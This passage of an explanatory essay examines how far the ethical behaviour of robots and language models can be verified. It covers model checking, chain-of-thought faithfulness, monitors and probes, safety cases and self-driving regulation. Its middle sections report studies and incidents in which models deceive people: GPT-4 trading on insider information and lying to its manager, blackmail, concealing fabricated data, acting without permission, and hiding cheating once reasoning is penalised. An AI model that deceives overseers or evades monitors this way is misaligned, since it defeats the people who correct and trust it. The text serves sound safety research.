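The hospital has to measure the 5 per cent, because it cannot be derived from the proof. But the engineer can tell from the proof that rewriting the rule will not reduce it and that she should work on the camera instead.

ETHAN has the same weakness. Charisi and colleagues note that it relies on other systems to identify which principles an action affects. If the planner fails to detect the people in a field, ETHAN receives the field without a label and the aircraft lands there, even though every verified property still holds. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech had earlier designed an "ethical governor" to veto unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons. According to Dennis and Fisher, the group openly assumed that a weapon could identify its targets accurately,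 and supplied the relevant information in advance in its case studies.

Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, "but we can show its actions are taken for the ...". Judges in an imitation test could not show this for the four robots that all stopped for the injured child. An engineer with a model checker could expose the robot whose rule depended on a person with a clipboard and the one whose rule depended on the likely damages. She could still miss the robot that stopped for anything small and red if its camera software reported every such thing as "injured child", because its rule would be sound and the fault would lie in how it acquired the belief.

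A model can also misrepresent the software itself. In an earlier project, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield analyzed a robot that tries to stop people from falling into a hole. They modeled it on a five-by-five grid and used a second checker to calculate probabilities. Bremner and colleagues report that the results differed greatly from those of the experiments. They concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model from decision code mixed in with the rest of a Python program, so in 2019 they kept the ethical rules separate and had software translate them automatically.

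The checker can avoid translation by working on the program itself. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) distinguishes this from checking a model because the tool goes through all the actual executions of the code, which usually takes more computing power. In 2019 the robots' rules were in Python while the checker worked on Java programs, so the team reported using the extra computing power without the benefit of checking the robots' own code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes an agent language whose programs the same checker can search exhaustively, using the code that the agent will run. The search happens before the agent starts work, so it doesn't slow the agent down. This removes the risk that the model differs from the software, but it doesn't show that a robot's camera captures its surroundings correctly.

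### Learned components

Verification is harder if the robot also learns how to make the decision. A checker needs discrete states and rules, which a single network that turns camera input into wheel commands does not provide. Dennis and Fisher say that formally verifying purely learned ethical behavior may be beyond current capabilities, so they use testing instead. Charisi and colleagues go further, arguing that learned components are likely to be unsuitable for critical systems because they are black boxes, whether they make the ethical decisions or only process the sensor data. That would rule out most useful camera systems, even those with a measured and acceptable error rate.

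One compromise is to let a learned component propose actions and have a small, verified program choose between them. In ETHAN, for example, the planner may use learning, and the proof covers only the choice. But the verified program can do no better than the best proposal. If the hospital robot's planner never suggests calling for help, the checker can correctly confirm that the robot picked the least bad option even though the child stays on the floor. This is why Bremner and colleagues gave their ethical software its own planner.

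Another compromise is for the machine to learn rules that people can read. The Andersons' GenEth does this, so an engineer can examine the principle it derives. Dennis and Fisher imagine a machine that learns its users' priorities, stores them as a ranking, and checks the ranking against standard scenarios whenever it changes. The hospital robot might learn that a patient hates interruptions and move "do not interrupt an escort" up its list. If that put the escort above helping an injured child, the ranking would fail the check and the robot would alert the staff. The check has to be small enough to run after every change, which is possible if it takes less than a minute but not if it takes three days.

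### The house that would not evacuate

A checker proves whatever property the engineer writes, including a bad one. The hospital's formula has several loopholes. F sets no deadline, so the robot could satisfy it by reporting the child days later. The formula requires that help knows about the child, but not that help comes. It also leaves out the patient, so a robot that abandoned her in the corridor to go to the nurses' station would pass.

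People can also approve a set of norms without seeing what the norms imply. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. Under this principle, an action with both good and bad effects is permissible only if, among other conditions, the good outweighs the bad and the bad effect is not the means to the good. The designers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. Then a fire breaks out at night:

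1. People can leave only if they can see.
2. They can see only if the lights are on.
3. Having the lights on counts as a bad effect.
4. This bad effect is a means to the good one, getting people to safety.
5. The principle therefore forbids it, although the total is 10 − 1 = +9.

So the house did not evacuate. Every entry in the model looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. The designers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a consequence of having the lights on. Having the lights on would then no longer be bad in itself, and the bad effect, using electricity, would not be a means to anything.

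The software applied double effect correctly, so a proof that it did would not have exposed this problem. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend a second kind of property, which describes a scenario and the conduct people want in it, such as "in any fire, by day or by night, the house evacuates". Somebody has to think of the scenario, but the checker can then vary everything else in it. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as events occur, to specify, verify and validate models of risk-based ethical decisions. Its review of earlier work mentions an ethical Turing test as a way to validate a machine's behavior. When used for validation, a comparison with people helps to check the specification.

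Formulas are also easy to get wrong. In the version of the 2019 paper in the University of the West of England's repository, the first and third formulas don't match the sentences that explain them. Under the paper's own definitions, the first means that whenever the robot picks an option, it is *not* safer for the human than the alternative. This is presumably a mistake in the write-up, since a robot that obeyed the first law would have failed the check. But a hospital committee approving the formula might also miss it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted.

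### Small changes

Even a good specification covers only the software that somebody checked. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield made small changes to a robot they had designed to act ethically, and it became competitive or even aggressive. Any robot that can protect people has to predict what will harm them, and the same predictions can also be used to harm them.

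An invented example shows how little may have to change. According to Dennis and Fisher, earlier robots from Winfield's laboratory scored each option with a weighted sum of measures such as the human's distance from danger and the robot's distance from its goal. Say that a robot rates two options from 0 to 1 for human safety and for progress towards its own goal, and that the designers multiply safety by 10 before adding the two:

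| Weight on human safety | Intercept the human (safety 0.9, goal 0.2) | Carry on (safety 0.1, goal 1.0) | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 2.0 | Intercept |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Carry on |
| −10 | −8.8 | 0.0 | Carry on |

With a weight of 0, the robot pursues its goal regardless of what happens to the human. Adding a minus sign to a weight of 10 is enough to make the robot favor options because they are dangerous to the human.

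If the hospital ran the model checker again on a robot altered like this, the property about human safety would fail and the counterexample would reveal the change. But somebody who altered a robot on purpose would have no reason to run the checker again. They could even write a specification that the robot always picks the most harmful option, and use the checker to prove that the robot meets it.

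The checker would miss some changes. Bremner and colleagues' robot treats two options as equally safe for the human if both leave the human more than a set distance from the dangerous object. This threshold was 1.5 meters in most of the trials. The checker considered only whether one option was better than, worse than or no different from another, not the distances themselves. All three properties would therefore still hold if somebody lowered the threshold to 10 centimeters. The robot would then treat an option that left the human 20 centimeters from danger as no worse than one that left them 2 meters away, and would choose between the two on other grounds.

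A hospital that relies on a proof should therefore approve one exact version of the software, including its thresholds and weights, and limit who can change it. It should also repeat the check after every update, which is another reason to keep the verified part small. These steps would not stop somebody from building an aggressive robot elsewhere. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that preventing it requires governance backed by law.

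## Whether a language model's stated reasons predict its conduct

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the robot's rules with a language model. The model receives a description of the corridor from the camera software, writes a few lines of reasoning and then chooses an action. Ward staff like the new robot because it handles situations that nobody wrote a rule for and explains its actions in plain English. But an engineer who wants to prove something about its decisions has no rules to give the model checker.

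A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To choose the next word, a computer turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, combines them with the weights in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every possible word. The weights are set by training, not chosen by developers. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whichever direction brings the output closer to an example or raises its score. If the robot reliably stops when a child is hurt and no staff are present, this is the joint effect of a great many weights, most of which also affect its output on unrelated subjects. Nobody writes a rule telling it to stop, and no single weight corresponds to that rule.

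Three things might replace the missing rules. The first is the model's chain of thought, which it writes in English before it acts. The second is its internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside the network as it runs, which help produce the action. The third is the written set of principles on which many developers train their models, which the hospital can read. To meet the verification standard, any of these would have to let the engineer predict the robot's conduct better than she could from its record alone.

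### Planting a hint

A model's chain of thought helps a verifier only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the output. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers usually test this by looking for inconsistent behavior, since they cannot easily interpret a model's internal mechanisms. One method is to add a cue to the question, check that it changed the answer, and see whether the model mentions it.

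In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a few solved multiple-choice questions before each new one, with the options ordered so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models began to favor (A) on the new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. In another version, the user suggested an answer. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this as rationalizing answers that came from superficial cues.

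In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic turned the method into a score in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, say D. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favors D.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to D.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions relying on the hint.

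Models also change their answers at random, so some of the switches have nothing to do with the hint. Say that in 1,000 questions with four options each, the model switches to the hinted option 200 times and to some other option 80 times. There are two such other options, so chance accounts for about 40 switches to each of them, and presumably for about 40 to the hinted one. That leaves 160 switches that the hint caused. If the model mentions the hint 50 times, its score is

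50 / (200 − 80/2) ≈ 31%,

not the 25 per cent that a simple count would give.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six environments where a planted shortcut earned full marks for a wrong answer. The model learned to use the shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the shortcut less than 2 per cent of the time. The hospital should find this more worrying than the results with hints, because a robot that had learned during training to stop for people with clipboards might never give the clipboard as a reason.

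*Lie to Me* (2026) reports hint tests on 12 reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases (69.7 per cent). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Scores depend on the judge that decides what counts as an acknowledgment, so it is hard to compare figures from different studies or confirm the apparent large improvement on 2025. The range is more useful to a hospital than the average, because if the robot's manufacturer switched model suppliers, the share of hidden influences that the robot acknowledges could fall by half without any visible change in its behavior.

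### Editing the reasoning, and reversing the question

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone spoils the argument for it, the argument was probably not producing the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models could often still reach the correct answer after such changes. The engineer could replace "the child is bleeding" with "the child is playing" in the robot's reasoning and see whether it still stops.

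She would have to read the rest of the robot's reasoning, though. If the robot writes "wait, the camera shows blood" and then stops, it has corrected the mistake openly, and its reasoning still explains its action. If it keeps writing as though the child were playing but then stops, something outside the text caused it to stop.

Neither method shows how often reasoning is unfaithful when nobody interferes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tests this with pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one place is further north than another and the same question with the places swapped. Some models answered "yes" to both and wrote an argument for each answer. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on.

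The same Claude model mentioned only a quarter of the hints. The two results are compatible because the first measures how often a particular kind of contradiction appears in ordinary use, and the second measures how often the model mentions a hidden influence when there is one. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the first figure, but the hospital would still need the second, because the rare emergency in which the robot goes wrong is likely to involve an influence that nobody intended.

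### When the reasoning gives the model away

Unfaithful reasoning is common enough that a chain of thought cannot be taken at face value, but the text can still be very informative. OpenAI published six reports of misbehavior by its models in September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, one model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user, and OpenAI said that models often followed instructions to hide mistakes. Anyone who read those instructions in time could have predicted the model's conduct. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI also cautioned that these individual cases do not show how often models misbehave.

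In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of a set of instances of cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought, but only 60 per cent when it could see just the actions. When the researchers penalized the monitored model during training for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but often stopped writing about it.

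The chain of thought is fragile evidence because training a model not to write alarming passages, the obvious response to finding one, can remove the warning without changing the behavior. OpenAI's guidelines now advise against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A hospital has to trust the manufacturer about how the model was trained, because it cannot tell from a clean chain of thought whether the robot has stopped planning to abandon patients or has only stopped writing those plans down.

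OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a monitor may catch a bad plan even if the reasoning omits some of what produced the plan. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra behaves better in alignment tests than its predecessor but is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so auditors need methods that do not depend on reading it.

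### Principles on paper

The hospital might prefer to read the principles behind the model. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave. In one common training method, a grader, often another model, checks answers against the written principles, and training then makes the kind of answer the grader rated higher more likely.

The principles therefore shape the weights, but the finished model doesn't look them up the way ETHAN looks up its ranking. Similarly, a nursing school's syllabus gives some idea of what its graduates know but doesn't show whether a particular graduate will stop in the corridor. Publishing the principles makes it clearer what the developer intended and whom to hold to account. To predict the model's conduct from them, the engineer needs separate evidence that the training worked.

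A model's stated principles don't always predict its conduct. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI's published principles call for honesty, so nobody could have predicted from them that this version would be less honest than the last.

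Even perfect training would not make all of a model's conduct predictable. *Governing AI through character*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's public texts, observes that words like "helpful", "honest", "harmless" and "respectful" do not form a consistent moral code. They can conflict within a single case and mean different things to different groups. The analysis uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral views into a principle, a score or an ordered list that developers can use in training, a process in which someone decides what to leave out. In the hospital, "be helpful" could mean getting the patient to her treatment or helping the child, and the engineer cannot tell which from the word. The answer may depend on the company's choice of examples and thresholds, which are usually much harder for outsiders to see than the principles.

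### What models say is right, and what they do

Snoswell and colleagues doubted that the ward could learn how the robot would act by asking it what it ought to do, and several experiments support them.

Hua Shen and colleagues tested whether language models' stated values match their actions in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). They asked models how far they agreed with each of 56 human values in 132 settings, which combined 12 countries with 11 social topics. The models then chose between two actions, one in keeping with the value and one against it. The choices often failed to match the stated values, by an amount that varied with the model and the setting. However, the models only chose between descriptions of actions, so the study compared two kinds of answer and did not observe conduct.

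In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation, working for a firm whose management disapproved of insider trading. A colleague in the simulation gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs, and then usually told its manager that it had relied on market information. In its private reasoning, it typically described the tip as inside information and noted the need to conceal it.

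In *Agentic Misalignment*, the blackmail experiment with the fictional executive, models similarly acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead anyway. In both experiments, the models' moral judgments were sound but a poor guide to what they did. Their reasoning about the task was a much better guide. A reader of GPT-4's private reasoning would have expected the trade, while the manager, who saw only its report afterwards, would have learned nothing.

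These are old models in stories designed to tempt them, and the rates don't apply to current models. Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to say how any model would act outside the simulation. Still, the results suggest that the hospital should record what the robot writes before it acts, compare this with how it moves, and give little weight to general statements about ethics or to reports written afterward.

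### Marking the reasoning

Benchmarks that score only verdicts cannot test whether a model's reasoning is good. *MoReBench* uses more than 23,000 expert criteria to score a model's reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require the model to identify someone's interest, weigh two considerations, or avoid a harmful recommendation. Another 150 examples test whether the model can reason within a particular ethical theory.

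The models' fairly poor results may be partly due to the scoring criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyzed the benchmark and found that the low scores depended partly on how the experts had worded their lists and what the lists covered. A model could lose marks for making a good point that nobody had anticipated. The reanalysis concludes that current models can identify the morally relevant facts in a structured dilemma and weigh them reasonably. It leaves open whether they reach their judgments for the right reasons, and whether they would do as well in messier situations where they have to find the relevant facts themselves.

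*Discerning What Matters* tested this by comparing models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard cases, which point out the moral issue to the reader, models generally did better than the ordinary people. On new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse. The corridor is like the second kind of case. A robot that reasons well about an injured child may never start that reasoning if its camera software lists her between a trolley and a fire door.

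Scores from different benchmarks may not measure the same thing. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that each benchmark defines moral competence differently, so their conclusions about models differ. One of them, MoralBench, adapts a psychological theory of six moral foundations, such as care and fairness, which was designed to describe people. A manufacturer could choose whichever benchmark favored its robot.

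### Telling competence from its facsimile

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, including Joshua May, *Nature*, 2026) proposes a different approach, using both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations to tell moral competence from imitation.

Because the model's training data contain the well-known dilemmas and centuries of commentary on them, the adversarial tests use cases it is unlikely to have encountered. They also try to exploit its ability to guess what people want to hear. One example in UAB involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relies on the case's superficial resemblance to incest, rather than on its facts, might condemn it.

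The researchers also recommend varying the details of a case, some of which should matter morally and some of which should not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. For the robot, the variations might look like this:

| What changes in the corridor | Should the robot still stop? |
|---|---|
| It is Tuesday instead of Monday | Yes |
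| The child is wearing blue instead of red | Yes |
| Nobody with a clipboard is watching | Yes |
| A doctor is already treating the child | No |
| The patient being escorted stops breathing | Probably not for the child |

A robot whose decision changes in the first three rows is responding to something irrelevant, and one that always stops has missed something relevant. The tests should also present the same case in different formats. UAB reports that models have given opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to write a brief reply or choose from a list.

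This is still a test of outputs, but the engineer uses it to check what the outputs depend on, not whether they resemble a human's. It therefore gives her evidence for the "what if" predictions that verification requires. If the robot has responded correctly to hundreds of such changes, she has some reason to expect it to respond correctly to the next one. But as with any staged test, she can vary only the details she thinks of.

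No clever test can solve the problem of cultural differences. May and his co-authors say that developing evaluations for particular cultures may require a global initiative. May himself does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

### Reading the network instead of the text

Because a model's stated reasons may not be faithful, interpretability researchers examine what happens inside the network, and sometimes they can show that a stated explanation is wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Asked how it got the correct answer, 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is valid but was not the method it had used. Inside the network, one set of pathways estimated the size of the sum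 while another worked out its last digit.

Tracing a calculation in this way takes a lot of work. A cheaper tool is a probe, a small program that looks for one pattern in the network's activity. Researchers collect cases in which they know, say, whether the model is lying, record the activity a₁, a₂ and so on at certain points in the network, and find the numbers w₁, w₂ and so on that best separate the two groups. For a new case, the probe calculates

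score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The probe doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. However, it may have learned to detect something that merely went along with lying in the examples, such as talk about money. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that it affected the action. To check that, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the action changes too.

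By 2026, such methods had moved from research papers into the supervision of working models. OpenAI uses probes as a first layer of monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, recounts that in November OpenAI also brought in the interpretability company Goodfire, as one of four outside assessors, to analyze its models' internals during training. These methods give developers evidence besides the chain of thought, but not anything like a list of the model's norms.

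### Safety cases for training

None of this evidence amounts to proof, so developers have begun to combine it in safety cases, a method borrowed from older safety-critical industries, where operators have long had to produce them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic applied the idea to its own models in 2024. It wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should still be clear enough to check and, ideally, put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

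In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines covered only training, not the use of a finished model. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced and said models needed a safety review before moving to each new stage.

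The outside assessments show what such an argument looks like in practice. thezvi quotes four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI:

- Training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not lead them to do so.
- They have not tried to do so during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The claims depend heavily on one another. If the reasoning behind subversion would not be detectable, the absence of known attempts during internal use means much less, because attempts could have gone unnoticed. A safety case is useful partly because it shows this dependence, which a long list of test results would hide. It can also mislead if only the company that wants to release the model checks it. Apollo plans to publish its findings, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable.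 thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

### How many errors the hospital can afford

The verification standard does not require certainty. The hospital already accepted camera software that recognizes 98 out of 100 hurt children, so it can't reject evidence about the robot's reasoning merely because that evidence is statistical. The size of the errors matters, as do the cases in which they occur and whether anyone has measured them.

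Suppose the language-model robot would abandon an injured child in one emergency out of 100. A monitor reads its chain of thought before it moves and, if the reasoning looks bad, halts the robot and calls a nurse. Say that the monitor catches 70 per cent of the bad decisions, roughly the rate at which models acknowledged hints in *Lie to Me*, and wrongly raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the good ones. (Admitting to a hint and revealing a plan to abandon a child are different things, so the 70 per cent is only an illustration.) In 10,000 emergencies, this would happen:

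| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot would abandon the child | 70 | 30 |
| The robot would act well | 495 | 9,405 |

The monitor predicts the robot's conduct very poorly. It is wrong 525 times, while someone who read nothing and always guessed that the robot would act well would be wrong only 100 times. To beat that guess, the monitor's overall error rate would have to be below 1 per cent, the rate at which the robot fails. In general, the rarer the failures, the more accurate a monitor that reads the robot's reasons has to be to improve on a prediction from the robot's record alone.

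It may be well worth having as an alarm. If a nurse is free to answer, it prevents 70 of the 100 abandonments but also makes 495 unnecessary calls. A hospital could reasonably use it to supervise the robot, but that would not verify the robot well enough to let it work alone.

Before letting the robot work alone, the hospital has to decide how many abandonments it can tolerate. If the robot would fail at rate f and the hospital tolerates a rate of t, the monitor may miss at most a share t/f of the failures. If f is one in 100 and t is one in 1,000, the limit is 10 per cent, and a monitor that misses 30 per cent leaves three times as many abandoned children as the hospital allows. A monitor that exceeds the limit does not justify leaving the robot unsupervised. Nor does one that raises more false alarms than the nurses can keep up with, since they will start to ignore it.

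Adding a probe might help. If it also misses 30 per cent of the bad decisions, and its misses are independent of the monitor's, both will miss only 9 of the 100, just within the limit. If both miss the same 30, the probe adds nothing. Independence is plausible if the two fail for unrelated reasons, but much less so if a model has learned to deceive in a way that affects both its text and its internal activity.

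These numbers are hard to establish. Even if the monitor caught every failure in a trial, the hospital would need to see 29 failures to be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in ten, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. That would take about 2,900 staged emergencies if one in 100 produced a failure, and about 290,000 if one in 10,000 did. Researchers plant hints and invent tempting scenarios largely because real failures are too rare to study, but they then have to assume that a model's reasoning about a planted temptation is as revealing as its reasoning about a real one.

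This assumption is the main difference between the robot's reasons and its camera. The camera may miss more children in dim light, but a hospital can test for that by dimming the lights. The chain of thought may be least informative when the robot is concealing something, and the next round of training can change how much it reveals. The hospital would have to repeat the measurements for every new version and be able to refuse an update. Until the manufacturer can show that the miss rate on failures nobody planted is below the hospital's limit, the language model can talk to the patient while they wait, but the decision about the child should stay with a rule that an engineer can check.

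## Both standards applied to automated driving

Governments that license driverless cars face the hospital's decision on a much larger scale. They must decide whether a machine may act unsupervised among strangers, including children, when a mistake can kill. Their laws use both standards, requiring the car to drive at least as well as a certain kind of human and the manufacturer to let inspectors examine how it manages risk. Unlike the hospital, regulators also have a record of the many millions of miles such cars have already driven.

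### The careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorize a car that can travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road in order to intervene. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles for judging what counts as safe. The principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall.

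This benchmark is stricter than the average driver. In a consultation on the draft principles, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the government points out that average drivers include people who are distracted or drunk. Suppose that attentive drivers cover 95 per cent of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while impaired drivers cover the other 5 per cent and have 20. The average is

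0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 crashes per million miles.

A car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average driver but 50 per cent more often than attentive drivers, so it would fail the comparison in the Act.

The benchmark resembles the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT) in that the car need not seem human-driven to other road users, but the human in the comparison is an ideal. The Act uses another imaginary human to define a traffic infraction. A car commits one if it does something that would be an offence with a person in control, assuming that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. A regulator can therefore find that a car broke the law without deciding whether software can intend anything.

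It is less clear how to tell whether a car meets the benchmark. The department's ten draft principles mostly describe behavior, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and signalling clearly. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the benchmark more concretely, as a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects driverless cars to cover too few miles in Britain in the near future to produce a statistically significant result, it has doubts about some local police data, and crash figures arrive only after a car is on the road. These are good reasons, but the alternative assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. A car might signal perfectly and obey every sign, yet fail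 to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. The Act therefore also requires the transport secretary to monitor the cars' performance and publish an annual report.

### What manufacturers have to show

The Act makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for keeping each car up to standard. The transport secretary can demand documents and interviews to find out "whether, how or why" a car committed an infraction. Giving false safety information or withholding required information can bring up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if the lie or omission concealed a heightened risk that then led to a death or serious injury. Prosecutors generally cannot use people's statements to these inquiries against them, except for offences such as lying to the inquiry. Aviation investigators offer witnesses similar protection.

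These duties reveal much about the company, but not necessarily much about the car's reasoning. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted the safety principles to include explainability. The department left it out because it considered other parts of the regulatory system better suited to deal with it. The transport secretary could therefore find that a car meets all ten principles without anyone having explained how it makes decisions.

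The United Nations (UN) rules combine a human benchmark with duties on process even more directly. According to Connected Automated Driving, the draft required a car to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. Manufacturers need a safety case and an audited safety management system to find and control hazards throughout the car's life. They must also store safety data in the car, keep reporting on its performance, and show that their simulations are credible. A Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on these measures than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

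The human benchmark can depend on the manufacturer's choices. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark, and accepted that they might use either a list of behaviors or a "reference driver", a model of how a person would react.

The reaction time assumed in such a model matters. Suppose a child steps out 25 meters ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, and the brakes slow the car by 7 meters per second each second. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops with about two meters to spare, while one who takes 1.5 seconds hits the child at about 24 miles per hour. If the manufacturer chooses the slower driver as its reference, an automated car that hits the child at that speed has done no worse than the human. Inspectors need to see the reaction time because the claim that the car "matches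 a competent driver" means little without it.

The European Union (EU) already has rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which date from 2022 and also require safety management, data recording and reports on cars in use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March. The table gives the position in early October 2026:

| Rules | Status |
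|---|---|
| UK Act | Law since May 2024, but the authorization scheme is not yet in operation |
| EU rules | In force, with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, lifted so far only for automated parking |
| UN regulation | Approved by vote in June 2026, but not yet in force |

Britain cannot authorize any car under the Act until the statement of safety principles takes effect. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to CMS, and the UK Government plans the necessary secondary legislation for the second half of 2027 at the latest, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. The EU limit described by Europalov still restricts robotaxis to small series. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that the amendment allows mass production of cars that park themselves.

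UN News expected the UN rules to take effect about a month after the vote. However, the formal notification by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. CTV News reports that officials expect it to take effect in January 2027. Countries also voted on identical rules under a second agreement, which includes the United States and China but does not require members to recognize one another's approvals.

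### Waymo against human drivers

The largest public comparison of driverless cars with humans concerns Waymo, a robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with nobody behind the wheel. The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and built the human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Human Progress gives these results:

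| Type of crash with a reported injury | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower |
| Single vehicle | 93% lower |
| With pedestrians | 92% lower |
| With cyclists | 82% lower |
| With motorcyclists | 82% lower |
| Side impact | 74% lower |

Crashes with serious injuries were 85 per cent less frequent, but that figure rests on very few events. At Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 such crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 12 over 56.7 million miles, and an 85 per cent reduction leaves about two. With two observed events, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 39 to 98 per cent. Even 39 per cent would be a large improvement. This is only a rough check, since the benchmark may cover a different period.

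The benchmark also depends on the city. Waymo's figures for crashes with serious injuries per million miles are:

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 0.00 | 0.15 |

A robotaxi with 0.2 serious crashes per million miles would look twice as safe as people in San Francisco and twice as dangerous as people in Phoenix. An average over both cities would hide this difference, and a company could make its cars look safer by comparing them with humans on more dangerous roads. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, not highways, which is a sensible match for most of its driving.

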